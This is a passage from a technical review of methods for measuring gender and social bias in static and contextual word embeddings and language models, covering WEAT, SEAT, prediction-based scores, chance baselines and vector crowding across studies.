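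WEAT scores and bias in the tasks rose and fell together only occasionally. On WinoBias, the correlation was moderate and positive for word2vec, but there was none for fastText. In English hate speech detection, there was no overall correlation. For one measure, the share of hate speech the program caught, the correlation was positive when the researchers had moved the vectors and negative when they had changed the text, so the two cancelled out. In Spanish, no overall correlation was positive. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that WEAT should not be used to measure progress in debiasing, but considered it useful for describing bias in human writing.

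Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, replied that the two measurements had mostly concerned different biases. The original WEAT lists do not compare occupations, whereas WinoBias is about physicians and secretaries. An embedding can associate poetry with women without placing "secretary" any nearer to "she". They therefore repeated the experiment with 45 versions of the embeddings and calculated WEAT with WinoBias's own occupations and pronouns:

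| Words used for WEAT | Correlation with WinoBias gap, word2vec | Correlation with WinoBias gap, fastText |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias occupations and pronouns | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Original WEAT lists | −0.16 to 0.11 | −0.22 to −0.08 |

The choice of words mattered far more than the choice of embedding. But Katô and Miyao also altered the embeddings with different words for each row, using an expanded list of the WinoBias words for the upper row and an expanded version of the WEAT lists for the lower row. The high correlations therefore show that the WEAT score and the coreference gap change together when job words are moved towards or away from gendered pronouns. This does not mean that WEAT would correctly rank two unaltered embeddings, such as word2vec and GloVe vectors trained on different texts.

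Matching the words didn't help with hate speech, where correlations for gender ranged from −0.14 to 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference is a special case, because the program has to link a pronoun to one of two job words, and WEAT compares those same words. Whether a tweet is hateful depends on much more than the vectors of a few insults.

This would also explain why hard debiasing worked so well on WinoBias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left the method out because it does not change a word's neighbours, and they expected it to lower WEAT scores without affecting the task. But in earlier experiments by Zhao and colleagues, replacing GloVe with hard-debiased vectors cut the gap from 21.3 to 7.9 points. The task compares job words with pronouns, and hard debiasing changes that relation, so it matters less that the jobs keep their old neighbours. Hard debiasing might help much less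 with the hiring program that Gonen and Goldberg imagined, which extends its preferences to similar words.

Even embeddings with a matched WEAT score of zero produced an F1 gap of about 10 points on WinoBias, so Katô and Miyao warn against using WEAT in place of the task-level test. Part of that gap probably comes from the task's training text. In the 2018 experiments, debiased vectors left a gap of 7.9 points, and most of it disappeared only when the program also trained on gender-swapped text.

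### Evidence from newer language models

The same dependence on matching appears in contextual models. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure of gender bias that had correlated strongly with task-level results when both came from the same dataset. When calculated on WinoBias instead, the measure accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in task-level results.

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) examined the internal representations of two large language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, as they predicted people's occupations from biographies. For each occupation, the researchers calculated how closely the model's prediction followed the position of a person's first name along a gender direction, then compared this with the bias in the model's actual predictions. Across occupations, the two measures had a correlation of 0.61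 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. This is better support for a link than the WEAT experiments with unmatched lists provide. However, because the study compares occupations within each model, it does not show that a model with a stronger internal signal makes more biased predictions, and the paper advises caution about using the signal to predict bias.

*Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes the conflicting findings to different metrics for the two kinds of bias, and applies a common measure of occupational gender bias to both. By this measure, the models' job stereotypes kept the same direction when the researchers adapted the models in different ways. This agrees with Katô and Miyao's view that it is important to measure the same thing in both cases.

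Abdullah X (2026) reports contrary evidence on social class in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*. The study tested eight language models with Chilean surnames, some of them typical of the elite. In one set of prompts, each model estimated a person's status from the surname alone. In another, it scored applications for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the name. Seven of the eight models clearly linked elite surnames with higher status than common ones, in one case by 62 percentage points. Yet the application scores hardly differed, and the strength of a model's association correlated at only 0.20 with the difference in its decisions.

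The study measured these associations from answers to prompts rather than from vectors, so it does not directly test the work on embeddings, though it parallels it. It covered only eight models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Most of the models also treated the applicants almost equally, which left little bias in their decisions for an association score to predict.

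## Testing BERT and later models

The ELMo results do not carry over to BERT. Researchers have tested BERT using one vector for a whole sentence, the vector for a single word inside a sentence, and its predictions for a missing word, and the results depend heavily on the method. For the association of men with careers and women with families, one study of BERT's smaller version found an effect size of −0.74 using sentence vectors and 0.67 using word vectors. Another study of BERT found 1.13 using predictions.

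### One vector for a whole sentence

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended WEAT from words to sentences. Its Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word from the WEAT lists into several templates that add as little meaning as possible, such as "This is Katie" and "Katie is here". SEAT then applies the WEAT formula to the sentence vectors, using one vector per sentence. For BERT, this is the vector for the special marker that comes before the first word of the input. For ELMo and GloVe, it is the average of the vectors for all the words in the sentence.

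The table shows two of the tests for GloVe, ELMo, the larger version of BERT, and GPT, an early OpenAI model that predicts the next word:

| Association | Input | GloVe | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | Single words | 1.50 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | Sentences | 1.56 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
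| Male names with career, female names with family | Single words | 1.81 | −0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | Sentences | 1.74 | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

BERT showed almost no gender bias on the career test, where only the GloVe results were statistically significant, but the test could easily have missed a stereotype. With single words, it also failed to find a significant link between flowers and pleasant words in BERT, even though that link is undisputed and common in ordinary text. With sentences, the flower test did give a significant result for BERT, but the effect was less than half as large as for GloVe.

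Researchers can also use sentences to test ideas that single words cannot express. Psychologists have found that people tend to see a woman in a typically male job as less competent than a man when her success is in doubt. May and colleagues tested for this with sentences such as "Katie is an engineer" and "The engineer is competent". BERT's effect size was 1.17, compared with 0.39 for templates that did not mention engineering. The larger effect was significant on its own, but not after correction for the number of tests in the study.

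Some p-values were inconsistent. The tests that contrast mathematics with the arts and science with the arts should give similar results, because both compare a technical field with an artistic one. For GloVe, both sentence tests had a p-value of 10⁻⁵, the lowest the program could produce. For BERT, the p-value was 10⁻⁵ for mathematics but 0.14 for science, and for GPT it was 0.89 for mathematics and 10⁻⁴ for science. Whether a researcher finds clear evidence of bias in BERT therefore depends on which of the two tests they run.

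May and colleagues offer two explanations. The templates may carry more meaning for these models than for people, or cosine may be a poor measure of similarity between such vectors. Using several templates per word also makes the p-values harder to interpret. It gives the permutation test more items, so a smaller difference can be significant, but sentences that differ only in their template, such as three about Katie, are not independent evidence. The extra items may be why the sentence tests found significant associations more often than the word tests, even though their effect sizes tended to be smaller.

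May and colleagues warn that SEAT "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence". BERT learned from ordinary human writing without any control for bias, so they consider it unreasonable to treat a weak result as evidence that the model is unbiased. SEAT is still in use. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025), for example, applies it to a model for ranking job data.

### The vector for a word inside a sentence

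Tan and Celis argue that a sentence vector can obscure bias because it also reflects the rest of the template. They kept the template sentences but used the vector for the word of interest, such as "Katie" in "Katie is here". They also added a test of occupations, which compares male and female first names with the stereotypically male and female jobs from WinoBias. The table shows the share of all their gender tests that were significant, and the effect sizes from the occupation test:

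| Model | Significant gender tests | Occupations, single words | Occupations, sentence vectors | Occupations, words in sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 73% | 1.59 | 1.48 | – |
| ELMo | 3% | 0.63 | 0.06 | −0.27 |
| BERT base | 32% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| BERT large | 12% | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| GPT | 35% | −0.38 | 1.74 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2, smaller | 24% | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2, larger | 15% | 0.46 | −0.27 | 0.43 |

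The percentages combine results from single words, sentence vectors and words in sentences, so they do not measure how well the new method works. They suggest that GloVe is the most biased model and ELMo the least, but they rest on few tests. GloVe has no separate vectors for words in sentences, so it had only 22 tests, of which 16 (73%) were significant. The other models had 34 tests each, of which 11 were significant for BERT base, four for BERT large and one for ELMo. Tan and Celis suspect that ELMo's low share is partly due to how it builds vectors for unfamiliar names from their letters, which may lose the names' associations.

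In the occupation test, both versions of BERT showed a smaller effect than GloVe, though BERT base's was still large by the usual convention. ELMo's effect of −0.27 would mean a slight lean against the stereotype, but it is not evidence of a real reversal. The permutation test counts only the splits that score higher than the original, so a negative effect has almost no chance of being significant.

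A single model's results can differ greatly depending on whether the test uses sentence vectors or word vectors. GPT's effect size on the occupation test was 1.74 with sentence vectors and 0.10 with word vectors. Across all the tests, including those on race, Tan and Celis found 93 cases in which at least one of the two methods gave a significant result. Both methods did in only 35 cases, word vectors alone in 34, and sentence vectors alone in 24, so a researcher who used only one method would have missed at least a quarter of the cases.

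Repeating a test can change the result. Tan and Celis used the code from May and colleagues, and their figures for GloVe and ELMo on the career test almost match those in the earlier paper. But for the larger BERT model with sentence vectors, Tan and Celis report −0.57, while May and colleagues report 0.08. Neither figure is significant, but the gap between them is larger than many of the differences between models.

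Tan and Celis also looked for a link between the models' bias and their training texts. GPT, which had the smallest positive effect on the occupation test, was trained on novels, where job words rarely occur in the same sentence as "he" or "she". BERT, which had the largest effects, was trained partly on Wikipedia, where they occur together much more often. Tan and Celis conclude that bias tends to pass from the text to the vectors, although ELMo does not fit the pattern.

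Their own counts give a different picture if we measure how unequally a text treats the two genders rather than how often it mentions jobs. In Wikipedia, the ratio of stereotypically male to stereotypically female jobs was 0.96 in sentences with male pronouns and 0.56 in sentences with female ones, or 1.7 times as high with male pronouns. In ELMo's training text, it was 2.4 times as high with male pronouns. By this measure, Wikipedia was the least stereotyped of the four texts and ELMo's the most, roughly the reverse of the order of the effect sizes.

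### Predicting a hidden word

BERT learned by predicting hidden words, so its predictions can also reveal associations, without any comparison of vectors. Kurita and colleagues turned this idea into a score, which they calculate in four steps:

1. Write a template sentence with a gendered word and a job, such as "He is a programmer".
2. Hide the gendered word and record the probability that BERT gives to "he" in the gap. This is the target probability.
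3. Hide the job as well and record the probability of "he" again. This is the prior probability, which reflects how likely "he" is in such a sentence when no job is visible.
4. Divide the target probability by the prior probability and take the logarithm.

The program repeats the procedure for "she" and subtracts the second result from the first. The difference is the log probability bias score:

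score = log(P(he, job visible) / P(he, job hidden)) − log(P(she, job visible) / P(she, job hidden))

In an example with invented probabilities, BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.40 and "she" 0.20 when the job is hidden, and 0.60 and 0.06 when the job is "engineer". The results are ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41 for "he" and ln(0.06 / 0.20) = −1.20 for "she", and the score is the difference, 1.61. This is the natural logarithm of 5, because "engineer" raises the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" from 2 to 10.

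The prior separates the effect of the job from BERT's general preference for one pronoun. If another job gave "he" a probability of 0.30 and "she" 0.20, its score would be −0.29, a lean towards women, although "he" would still be the more likely word. A score of zero therefore means only that the job makes no difference, not that BERT treats the genders equally, and a program that always chose the more likely pronoun could still write "he" for every job.

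Kurita and colleagues compared their score with WEAT, for which they took word vectors from BERT's last layer. An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 0.01 level:

| Association | WEAT on GloVe | WEAT on BERT | Log probability score on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.54* | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| Men and women, career and family | 1.81* | 0.50 | 1.13* |
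| Men and women, mathematics and arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| Men and women, science and arts | 1.25* | 0.88 | 0.96* |

WEAT gave no significant results for BERT, even for flowers and insects, while the new score was significant in every test. This is good evidence that BERT has associations that WEAT can miss. It is weaker evidence that predictions are a better basis for a test than vectors, because the two tests also used different words. Many words from the original lists made the template ungrammatical, so Kurita and colleagues replaced them with "he", "she", "men", "women", "boys" and "girls" for their own score, but kept the original lists, which include first names, for WEAT. The permutation tests also differed, since WEAT shuffles the words for men and women and the new test shuffles the words for careers and families. For science, the effect sizes were close, 0.88 and 0.96, but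 only the new score's was significant.

Kurita and colleagues tested BERT on the job titles in the 1,000 highest-salary records from a county in Maryland. In 88.5% of these records, some of which may share a title, BERT associated the job title more strongly with "he" than with "she". It also associated 84.0% of technology skills, 80.0% of positive character traits and 78.9% of negative ones more strongly with "he", so the result for job titles may not reflect a specific link between men and prestigious jobs.

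If four out of five adjectives lean male whether they are flattering or not, much of the 88.5% probably reflects a general tendency to favour "he" rather than the status of the jobs. The prior may be one cause, because if BERT gives "she" an unusually high probability when the second word is hidden, almost any visible word will seem to favour "he". The study has no figure for badly paid jobs, so it can't show how much of the result depends on salary.

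### From predictions to pronoun resolution

Kurita and colleagues also tested whether BERT's bias affects the task of deciding whom a pronoun refers to. They used GAP, a collection of Wikipedia passages in which a pronoun refers to one of two named people or to neither, and trained a small network to choose among these options using BERT's vectors. The training data contained 1,000 pronouns of each gender, of which 103 male and 98 female pronouns referred to neither person.

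The network gave "neither" an average probability of 11.5% for male pronouns and 13.9% for female ones, although "neither" was the correct answer slightly less often for women. The difference was significant, and Kurita and colleagues attribute it to BERT because the training data were balanced. Such a program would fail to connect "she" with a named woman slightly more often than "he" with a named man.

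They then sorted the passages by topic and used their score to measure how male each topic was. The network was more likely to choose "neither" for a female pronoun when the topic was more male. The paper's introduction calls this relation "highly correlated", but the correlation was only 0.207, so the topic's score accounted for about 4% of the variation. The topics were also not occupations, so the result is modest evidence of a link between the score and the task, and little evidence about job stereotypes.

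### Comparing the score with the workforce

Bartl and colleagues applied the score to 60 occupations from the US labour statistics for 2019. Twenty had the highest shares of women, twenty had the lowest, and twenty were split almost evenly. They used five templates, such as "My mother, the firefighter, had a good day at work", and 18 words or phrases for people, which gave 5,400 sentences. For each group of jobs, they report how much the job raises or lowers the probability of female and male words. Subtracting the female figure from the male one gives the log probability bias score:

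| Jobs | Share of women | Female words | Male words | Bias score | Bias score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly women | 88.3–98.7% | 0.50 | −0.68 | −1.18 | −0.50 |
| Evenly split | 48.5–53.3% | −0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.13 |
| Mostly men | 0.7–3.3% | −0.83 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

On average, BERT's associations followed the workforce for jobs held mostly by men or mostly by women, but they leaned male for evenly split jobs. Naming an evenly split job multiplied the odds of a male word over a female one by about 1.5. Bartl and colleagues conclude that BERT reflects stereotypes as well as employment, and that the default worker is male unless women typically do the job. Garg and colleagues had found a similar male lean for evenly split jobs in static embeddings trained on historical texts.

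The results for individual jobs follow the workforce less closely. "Nurse", "receptionist" and "housekeeper" had strong female associations, while "dental hygienist" and "paralegal" had almost no gender association, although women hold at least 88% of these jobs too. The rarer titles may appear too seldom in BERT's training text for it to learn an association. Ambiguous words cause further errors. "Taper", which in the labour statistics means someone who seals the joints between wall panels, produced different results from the other male-dominated jobs, probably because the word usually means "to become narrower".

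Bartl and colleagues then trained BERT further on GAP passages in which they had swapped the genders. This brought all three averages closer to zero (last column of the table). The female words changed much more than the male ones, and the evenly split jobs ended up with a slight female lean. One reason may be that the swapped text contained somewhat more female words and names than male ones.

*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (Hossain, Haque and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger reduction in a related score, which also uses predictions for hidden words in sentences about professions. Further training on gender-balanced text lowered BERT's bias from 1.27 to 0.08 for "he" and "she", and from 2.51 to 0.36 for "his" and "her". Before this training, the score was about twice as high for the second pair as for the first, so it depends heavily on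 the choice of pronouns. The low scores after training also need some caution, because the training teaches BERT to predict both genders equally often in similar sentences, which is almost exactly what the score measures. As with direct bias after hard debiasing, a score near zero does not rule out other traces of gender.

### Languages that mark gender in the job title

The method failed in German. German job titles usually have a masculine and a feminine form, so a sentence about a mother who is a firefighter uses "Feuerwehrfrau", which contains the word for "woman". When Bartl and colleagues hid the word "mother", the job title still revealed the gender. In all three groups of jobs, the average association was about 2.1 for female words and about 1.4 for male words. Because these scores were the same for jobs held by women and jobs held by men, they measured grammar rather than stereotypes.

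For languages with grammatical gender, *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) searched for similar job titles using the feminine and masculine forms of each title, then compared the two lists of results. A model without gender bias would return the same jobs in the same order. All the models tested showed some bias, and the two lists tended to differ more in German than in the other languages.

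Dutch is between English and German in this respect. Many jobs have a feminine form, such as "verpleegster" for a female nurse, but the basic form, "verpleger", can refer to anyone. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) used this in *Is She Even Relevant?* to test whether a contextual model takes account of gender when the sentence states it. They trained a Dutch BERT from scratch on about 26 million words from 508 books, less than a hundredth of the original English BERT's training data.

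They first collected vectors for gendered words such as "man" and "vrouw" (woman) and trained a classifier that separated the two groups with more than 92% accuracy. They used the line it learned as the gender direction. They then took sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" (the woman is a plumber) and checked whether the vector for "loodgieter" was on the female or the male side. The female side is correct here because the sentence is about a woman.

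The job's vector was on the correct side in 82.5% of the sentences that matched the stereotype and in 43.7% of those that did not. For women in stereotypically male jobs, the figure was 83% when the job had a feminine ending but only 9% when it had the basic form. Turning the accuracies for the basic forms into shares on the male side makes the pattern clearer:

| Job, in its basic form | Male side when the sentence is about a man | Male side when it is about a woman |
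|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93% | 91% |
| Stereotypically female | 40% | 40% |

The person in the sentence made almost no difference, which is surprising because a contextual embedding is supposed to adapt a word's vector to the sentence. Klein and colleagues conclude that associations learned in training often outweigh explicit information about gender.

There are other possible explanations. The table shows only which side of the line a vector falls on, so a shift that does not cross the line would not appear in it. The line is also based on words that are themselves gendered, and the model may store the gender of a person with a neutral job title elsewhere. Results from ELMo give some reason to think so, because the classifier in the 2019 coreference study usually recognised women from the vectors for job words. That classifier could use any part of the vector, whereas Klein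 and colleagues measured a single direction in the last layer. A model trained on so little text may also handle context less well than a full-sized BERT. The study is good evidence about this Dutch model, but not about BERT in general.

### Large language models

Large language models also compute a vector for each word in its context, but outside researchers can examine these vectors only if the developer publishes the model. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* studied four such models with between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). It adapted the method that Basta and colleagues had used for ELMo and again found one main gender direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, classifying first names as female or male by their position along this direction was 75.2% accurate, compared with 75.5% using the full vector.

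The study then tested whether an occupation changes the gender of a name. It inserted 470 first names and 28 occupations into a question of the form "Jamie is a nurse. Is Jamie male or female?" These models process text from left to right, so only the vector for the second "Jamie" can depend on the job. Stereotypically female jobs moved that vector towards the female side and made "female" a more likely answer, and stereotypically male jobs had the opposite effect. In three of the four models, names that clearly belong to one gender changed less than ambiguous ones. Unlike the job words in the Dutch BERT, these names were affected by the sentence, but the effect followed gender stereotypes about jobs.

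Developers train most current models further before release, partly to make them less biased. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested the text that OLMo 3 7B writes, rather than its vectors, at each stage of this process. The model wrote short stories about people in 15 occupations without being told their gender, and another program determined whether the person in each story was a woman or a man.

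The further training used example answers in the first stage, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally tasks with answers that a program can check. The odds that the person in a story was a woman were 2.31 times those for the original model after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. For example, if the original model had written about a woman in 40% of the stories, the final one would do so in about 68%. For all but the most male-dominated jobs, the share of women in the stories was higher than in the US workforce.

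The differences between jobs remained, however. The odds of a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and only 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. Evenly split jobs leaned male in BERT and most jobs leaned female in OLMo 3, but both models ranked occupations in a stereotyped order. An average over all occupations would show the shift towards women but hide this shared order. The examples from the first stage do not explain the shift, because female words were only 7.7% more frequent in them than male words, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men.

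### Embedding models for recruitment

Companies also use newer models that turn a whole job advertisement or CV into one vector, so that a program can match CVs to advertisements. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, applied WEAT to two of these models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. They compared 20 job titles that suggest ambition, such as "Regional Director", with 20 that suggest care or cooperation, such as "Patient Care Coordinator". The ambitious titles were closer to male words, with effect sizes of 1.42 for Gemma and 1.45 for Qwen3. For full job descriptions, Gemma's effect size was 1.01.

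These effects are almost as large as those Caliskan and colleagues found in static embeddings, so the associations have not disappeared from newer models. But the researchers had a language model write the advertisements to fit the two styles and then edited them, so the results do not show how strongly newer models associate ordinary job titles with gender.

In the same study, six chat models rated how well each job suited male and female candidates who were otherwise identical. Women received an average of 6.72 out of 10 for the ambitious advertisements and 7.53 for the cooperative ones. For men, the difference was smaller and not significant. When the models were given only the job titles, the ratings did not differ significantly for either gender, even though the titles had produced the largest effect sizes in WEAT. The chat models were not the same as the embedding models, so this is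 not a direct test of whether WEAT predicts decisions. But a high WEAT score for a set of job titles does not prove that those titles will affect a recommendation.

*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) measures bias in embedding models for recruitment with 99,000 real biographies from 28 professions, which avoids invented job titles and short word lists. For each profession, it calculates the average cosine similarity between women's and men's biographies, and counts a higher average as less bias. But some models give almost any two texts a high cosine similarity, so they would appear less biased even if they separated women from men as clearly as other models do.

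## Whether scores from different models can be compared

ELMo's direct bias of 0.03 is lower than word2vec's 0.08, but the two figures come from different vector spaces. They show a difference in bias only if the same cosine means the same thing in both spaces, and in general it does not. The size of a cosine also depends on factors unrelated to gender, including how many numbers a vector contains, how evenly the vectors spread through the space, and technical choices such as which layer is used.

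### The chance level of direct bias

Vectors without any gender content would still get a direct bias above zero. A random vector is almost never at exactly 90 degrees to the gender direction, and because direct bias averages absolute values, small leans to either side add up instead of cancelling. Neither Bolukbasi and colleagues nor Basta and colleagues worked out the score that random vectors would get, so the following calculation is not theirs. It takes three steps:

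1. Take a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions and rotate the axes so that the gender direction, g, becomes the first axis. The cosine between the vector and g is now simply the vector's first coordinate.
2. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate differs from the others, so each square averages 1/d. The standard deviation of a coordinate is therefore 1/√d.
3. With hundreds of dimensions, the coordinate closely follows a normal distribution around zero. The mean absolute value of such a distribution is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation.

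Multiplying the last two results gives the chance level:

chance level ≈ √(2/(πd))

| Vectors | Dimensions | Chance level | Reported direct bias | Score divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 300 | 0.046 | 0.08 | 1.7 |
| ELMo, one layer | 1,024 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| ELMo, three layers joined | 3,072 | 0.014 | 0.03 | 2.1 |

Basta and colleagues did not state which ELMo layers they used, so the last two rows cover two possibilities. If they used a single layer, ELMo's score is closer to chance than word2vec's. If they joined all three, ELMo's score is further above chance than word2vec's, even though it is less than half as high.

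For a single layer, the result also depends on how we correct for chance. Word2vec's raw score is 2.7 times ELMo's. Dividing each score by its chance level reduces this ratio to about 1.4, but subtracting the chance level leaves 0.034 for word2vec and 0.005 for ELMo, a ratio of about seven. The calculation therefore shows only that chance could account for more than half of word2vec's score and about five sixths of ELMo's, not that ELMo is as biased as word2vec. ELMo's reported 0.03 is also rounded, so the unrounded score could be anything from 0.025, which is the chance level, to 0.035.

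Real word vectors are not random, so the formula is only a rough guide. In Basta's later tests with ELMo's last layer, direct bias was 0.021 for the medical sentences, below the calculated chance level, and 0.050 for the parliamentary sentences, twice that level. A better baseline is the score of unrelated words in the same space, such as "gravel", "bracket" and "Tuesday". If a few hundred such words average 0.06 and the occupations average 0.08, only the difference is evidence about occupations. The unrelated words should be about as frequent as the job words and, with a contextual model, should come from the same kind of sentences.

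### Contextual vectors crowd into a narrow cone

The formula assumes that vectors point evenly in all directions. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) tested this for ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 by calculating the average cosine between randomly chosen words in different sentences, which would be zero if the vectors were evenly spread. It was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which does not yet use the surrounding sentence. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer, where the vectors of two random words point in nearly the same direction on average. The vectors therefore occupy a narrow cone instead of the whole space.

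A cosine is hard to interpret without knowing the average cosine between random words in the same layer. Suppose the vectors for "nurse" in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words in that layer average 0.99, the vectors for "nurse" differ more from one another than those of random words do, even though 0.95 alone would suggest that the sentence hardly matters. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the random-word average for each layer.

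Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that most of the crowding comes from between one and five dimensions, which they call "rogue" dimensions. They split each cosine into the contributions of the individual dimensions, then removed the largest contributor and checked how well the new cosines matched the old ones. The table includes XLNet, another language model from 2019:

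| Model | Average cosine of random words | Share from the largest dimension | Variation in cosines still explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.13 | 3% | 99.8% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 98.7% |
| BERT, layer 11 of 12 | 0.51 | 88% | 4.6% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 of 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 81.9% |
| XLNet, layer 11 of 12 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12.4% |

In BERT's next-to-last layer, removing one of the 768 dimensions almost completely changed which words were similar. Dimensions like this one mainly reflect punctuation and a word's position in the text. Setting them to zero barely affected the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, though it affected BERT's more. Cosine similarity in these layers can therefore depend mostly on dimensions that have little effect on the model's behaviour.

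The simplest correction is standardisation, which subtracts each dimension's average over a large sample of words and divides the result by the dimension's standard deviation, so that no dimension dominates. After this step, cosines agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in all layers except BERT's early ones. Subtracting only the average was not enough for the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also vary greatly from word to word. Standardisation is a reasonable precaution for bias scores, but Timkey and van Schijndel tested neither ELMo nor gender bias, so their results do not prove that it makes those scores accurate.

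### How crowding changes different scores

Crowding raises some bias scores and lowers others. Suppose the unit vectors for "she" and "he" have a cosine of 0.50 with each other, and "nurse" has a cosine of 0.40 with "she" and 0.20 with "he". Now add the same component, of length 3, to all three vectors, in a direction at right angles to everything they already contain. The differences between the words stay the same, but each vector's length grows from 1 to √10, and the cosines change:

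| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of "nurse" with "she" | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Cosine of "nurse" with "he" | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Average of the two | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Difference between the two | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Cosine with the line from "he" to "she" | 0.20 | 0.06 |

A score triples if it averages cosines with gendered words and falls to a tenth of its value if it subtracts them. Direct bias falls to about a third. The WEAT effect size would not change because it does not depend on scale. In a real model, the shared component also varies between words, which adds noise to the effect size.

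### Scoring both kinds of embedding in the same way

Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, removed one obstacle to comparison by converting contextual models into static embeddings. For each word, they collected Wikipedia sentences containing it, computed its vector in each sentence, and averaged the vectors. They could then apply the same formulas and word lists to these averages as to word2vec and GloVe vectors. They converted BERT, GPT-2, XLNet, RoBERTa (a version of BERT trained longer on more text) and DistilBERT (a smaller copy of BERT), but not ELMo.

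The averaged vectors are usable as word embeddings. On a standard test of word similarity, those from the larger BERT model had a correlation of 0.52 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for word2vec and 0.37 for GloVe. The vectors improved as the number of sentences increased, and averaging worked much better than giving the model the word on its own.

For the bias tests, Bommasani and colleagues used 20 sentences per word and a layer about a quarter of the way up each model. The table shows three of their gender scores for professions. The second column divides direct bias by the chance level from the formula above:

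| Model | Direct bias | Direct bias divided by chance | Difference between male and female cosines | Average cosine with gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.050 | 1.1 | 0.075 | 0.24 |
| GloVe | 0.080 | 1.7 | 0.074 | 0.20 |
| BERT base | 0.074 | 2.6 | 0.031 | 0.32 |
| BERT large | 0.052 | 2.1 | 0.046 | 0.23 |
| RoBERTa base | 0.041 | 1.4 | 0.008 | 0.85 |
| XLNet base | 0.084 | 2.9 | 0.061 | 0.34 |
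| GPT-2 | 0.493 | 17 | 0.018 | 0.65 |

RoBERTa is the least biased model in the table by direct bias and by the difference in cosines, but the most biased by the average cosine. GPT-2 has by far the highest direct bias but one of the smallest differences in cosines. All the contextual models are less biased than the static ones by the difference in cosines, but most are more biased by the average cosine. Crowding would produce this pattern even if gender content didn't change, so neither of these two measures shows which kind of embedding is less biased.

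The direct bias column has a separate problem. Word2vec scores 0.050 here and 0.08 in the original study, although both used the Google News vectors and the same ten definitional pairs. Bommasani and colleagues used a different list of professions, but theirs included "actress", "waitress" and "congressman", which should have raised the score. The difference may come from how they found the gender direction. Their formula applies principal component analysis to the ten male–female differences. The standard version first subtracts the average of its inputs, which here would remove what the ten pairs have in common. In the original method, subtracting the average changes nothing, because each pair contributes two opposite vectors and the average is already zero.

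If this is what happened, the column does not measure gender reliably, and GPT-2's 0.493 may reflect a rogue dimension. Bommasani and colleagues doubt these scores because, for most of the converted models, the first component explained less than 35% of the variation among the pairs. In any case, figures from different papers may not be comparable, since the same vectors scored 0.050 in one paper and 0.08 in another.

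Even a sound score for averaged vectors would describe only part of a contextual model. Ethayarajh found that, on average, a single fixed vector could explain less than 5% of the variation in a word's contextual vectors. The average vector for "nurse" summarizes how the model represents the word across many sentences, but does not show how it represents a particular nurse in one of them.

### Layers, word pieces and templates

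A score can change with the layer it is taken from, and the pattern across layers depends on the measure. In BERT base, Bommasani and colleagues found that the average cosine rose from layer to layer and peaked in the next-to-last one. The difference in cosines stayed mostly level, and a version based on distances instead of angles was highest near the start and end of the model. The average cosine follows the crowding, which in BERT is also strongest in the next-to-last layer. Two models could therefore rank differently when compared by their last layers than by their early ones.

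BERT base and BERT large also had clearly different patterns across their layers, although they were trained on the same text. The training text therefore does not fully determine a model's score. The architecture, training procedure and random initial weights may all contribute.

BERT splits some words into pieces, so researchers must also choose how to get one vector from a sentence containing such a word. A Stanford course handout gives the example of "kitten", which BERT splits into "kit" and "ten". *The BIAS Detection Framework* (Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues, 2024) describes three common methods: using the vector for the marker at the start of the sentence, as May and colleagues did; using the vector for the word's first piece, as Tan and Celis did; or averaging the vectors for all its pieces. With the second method, "kitten" gets the vector for "kit", which the rest of the sentence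 also influences.

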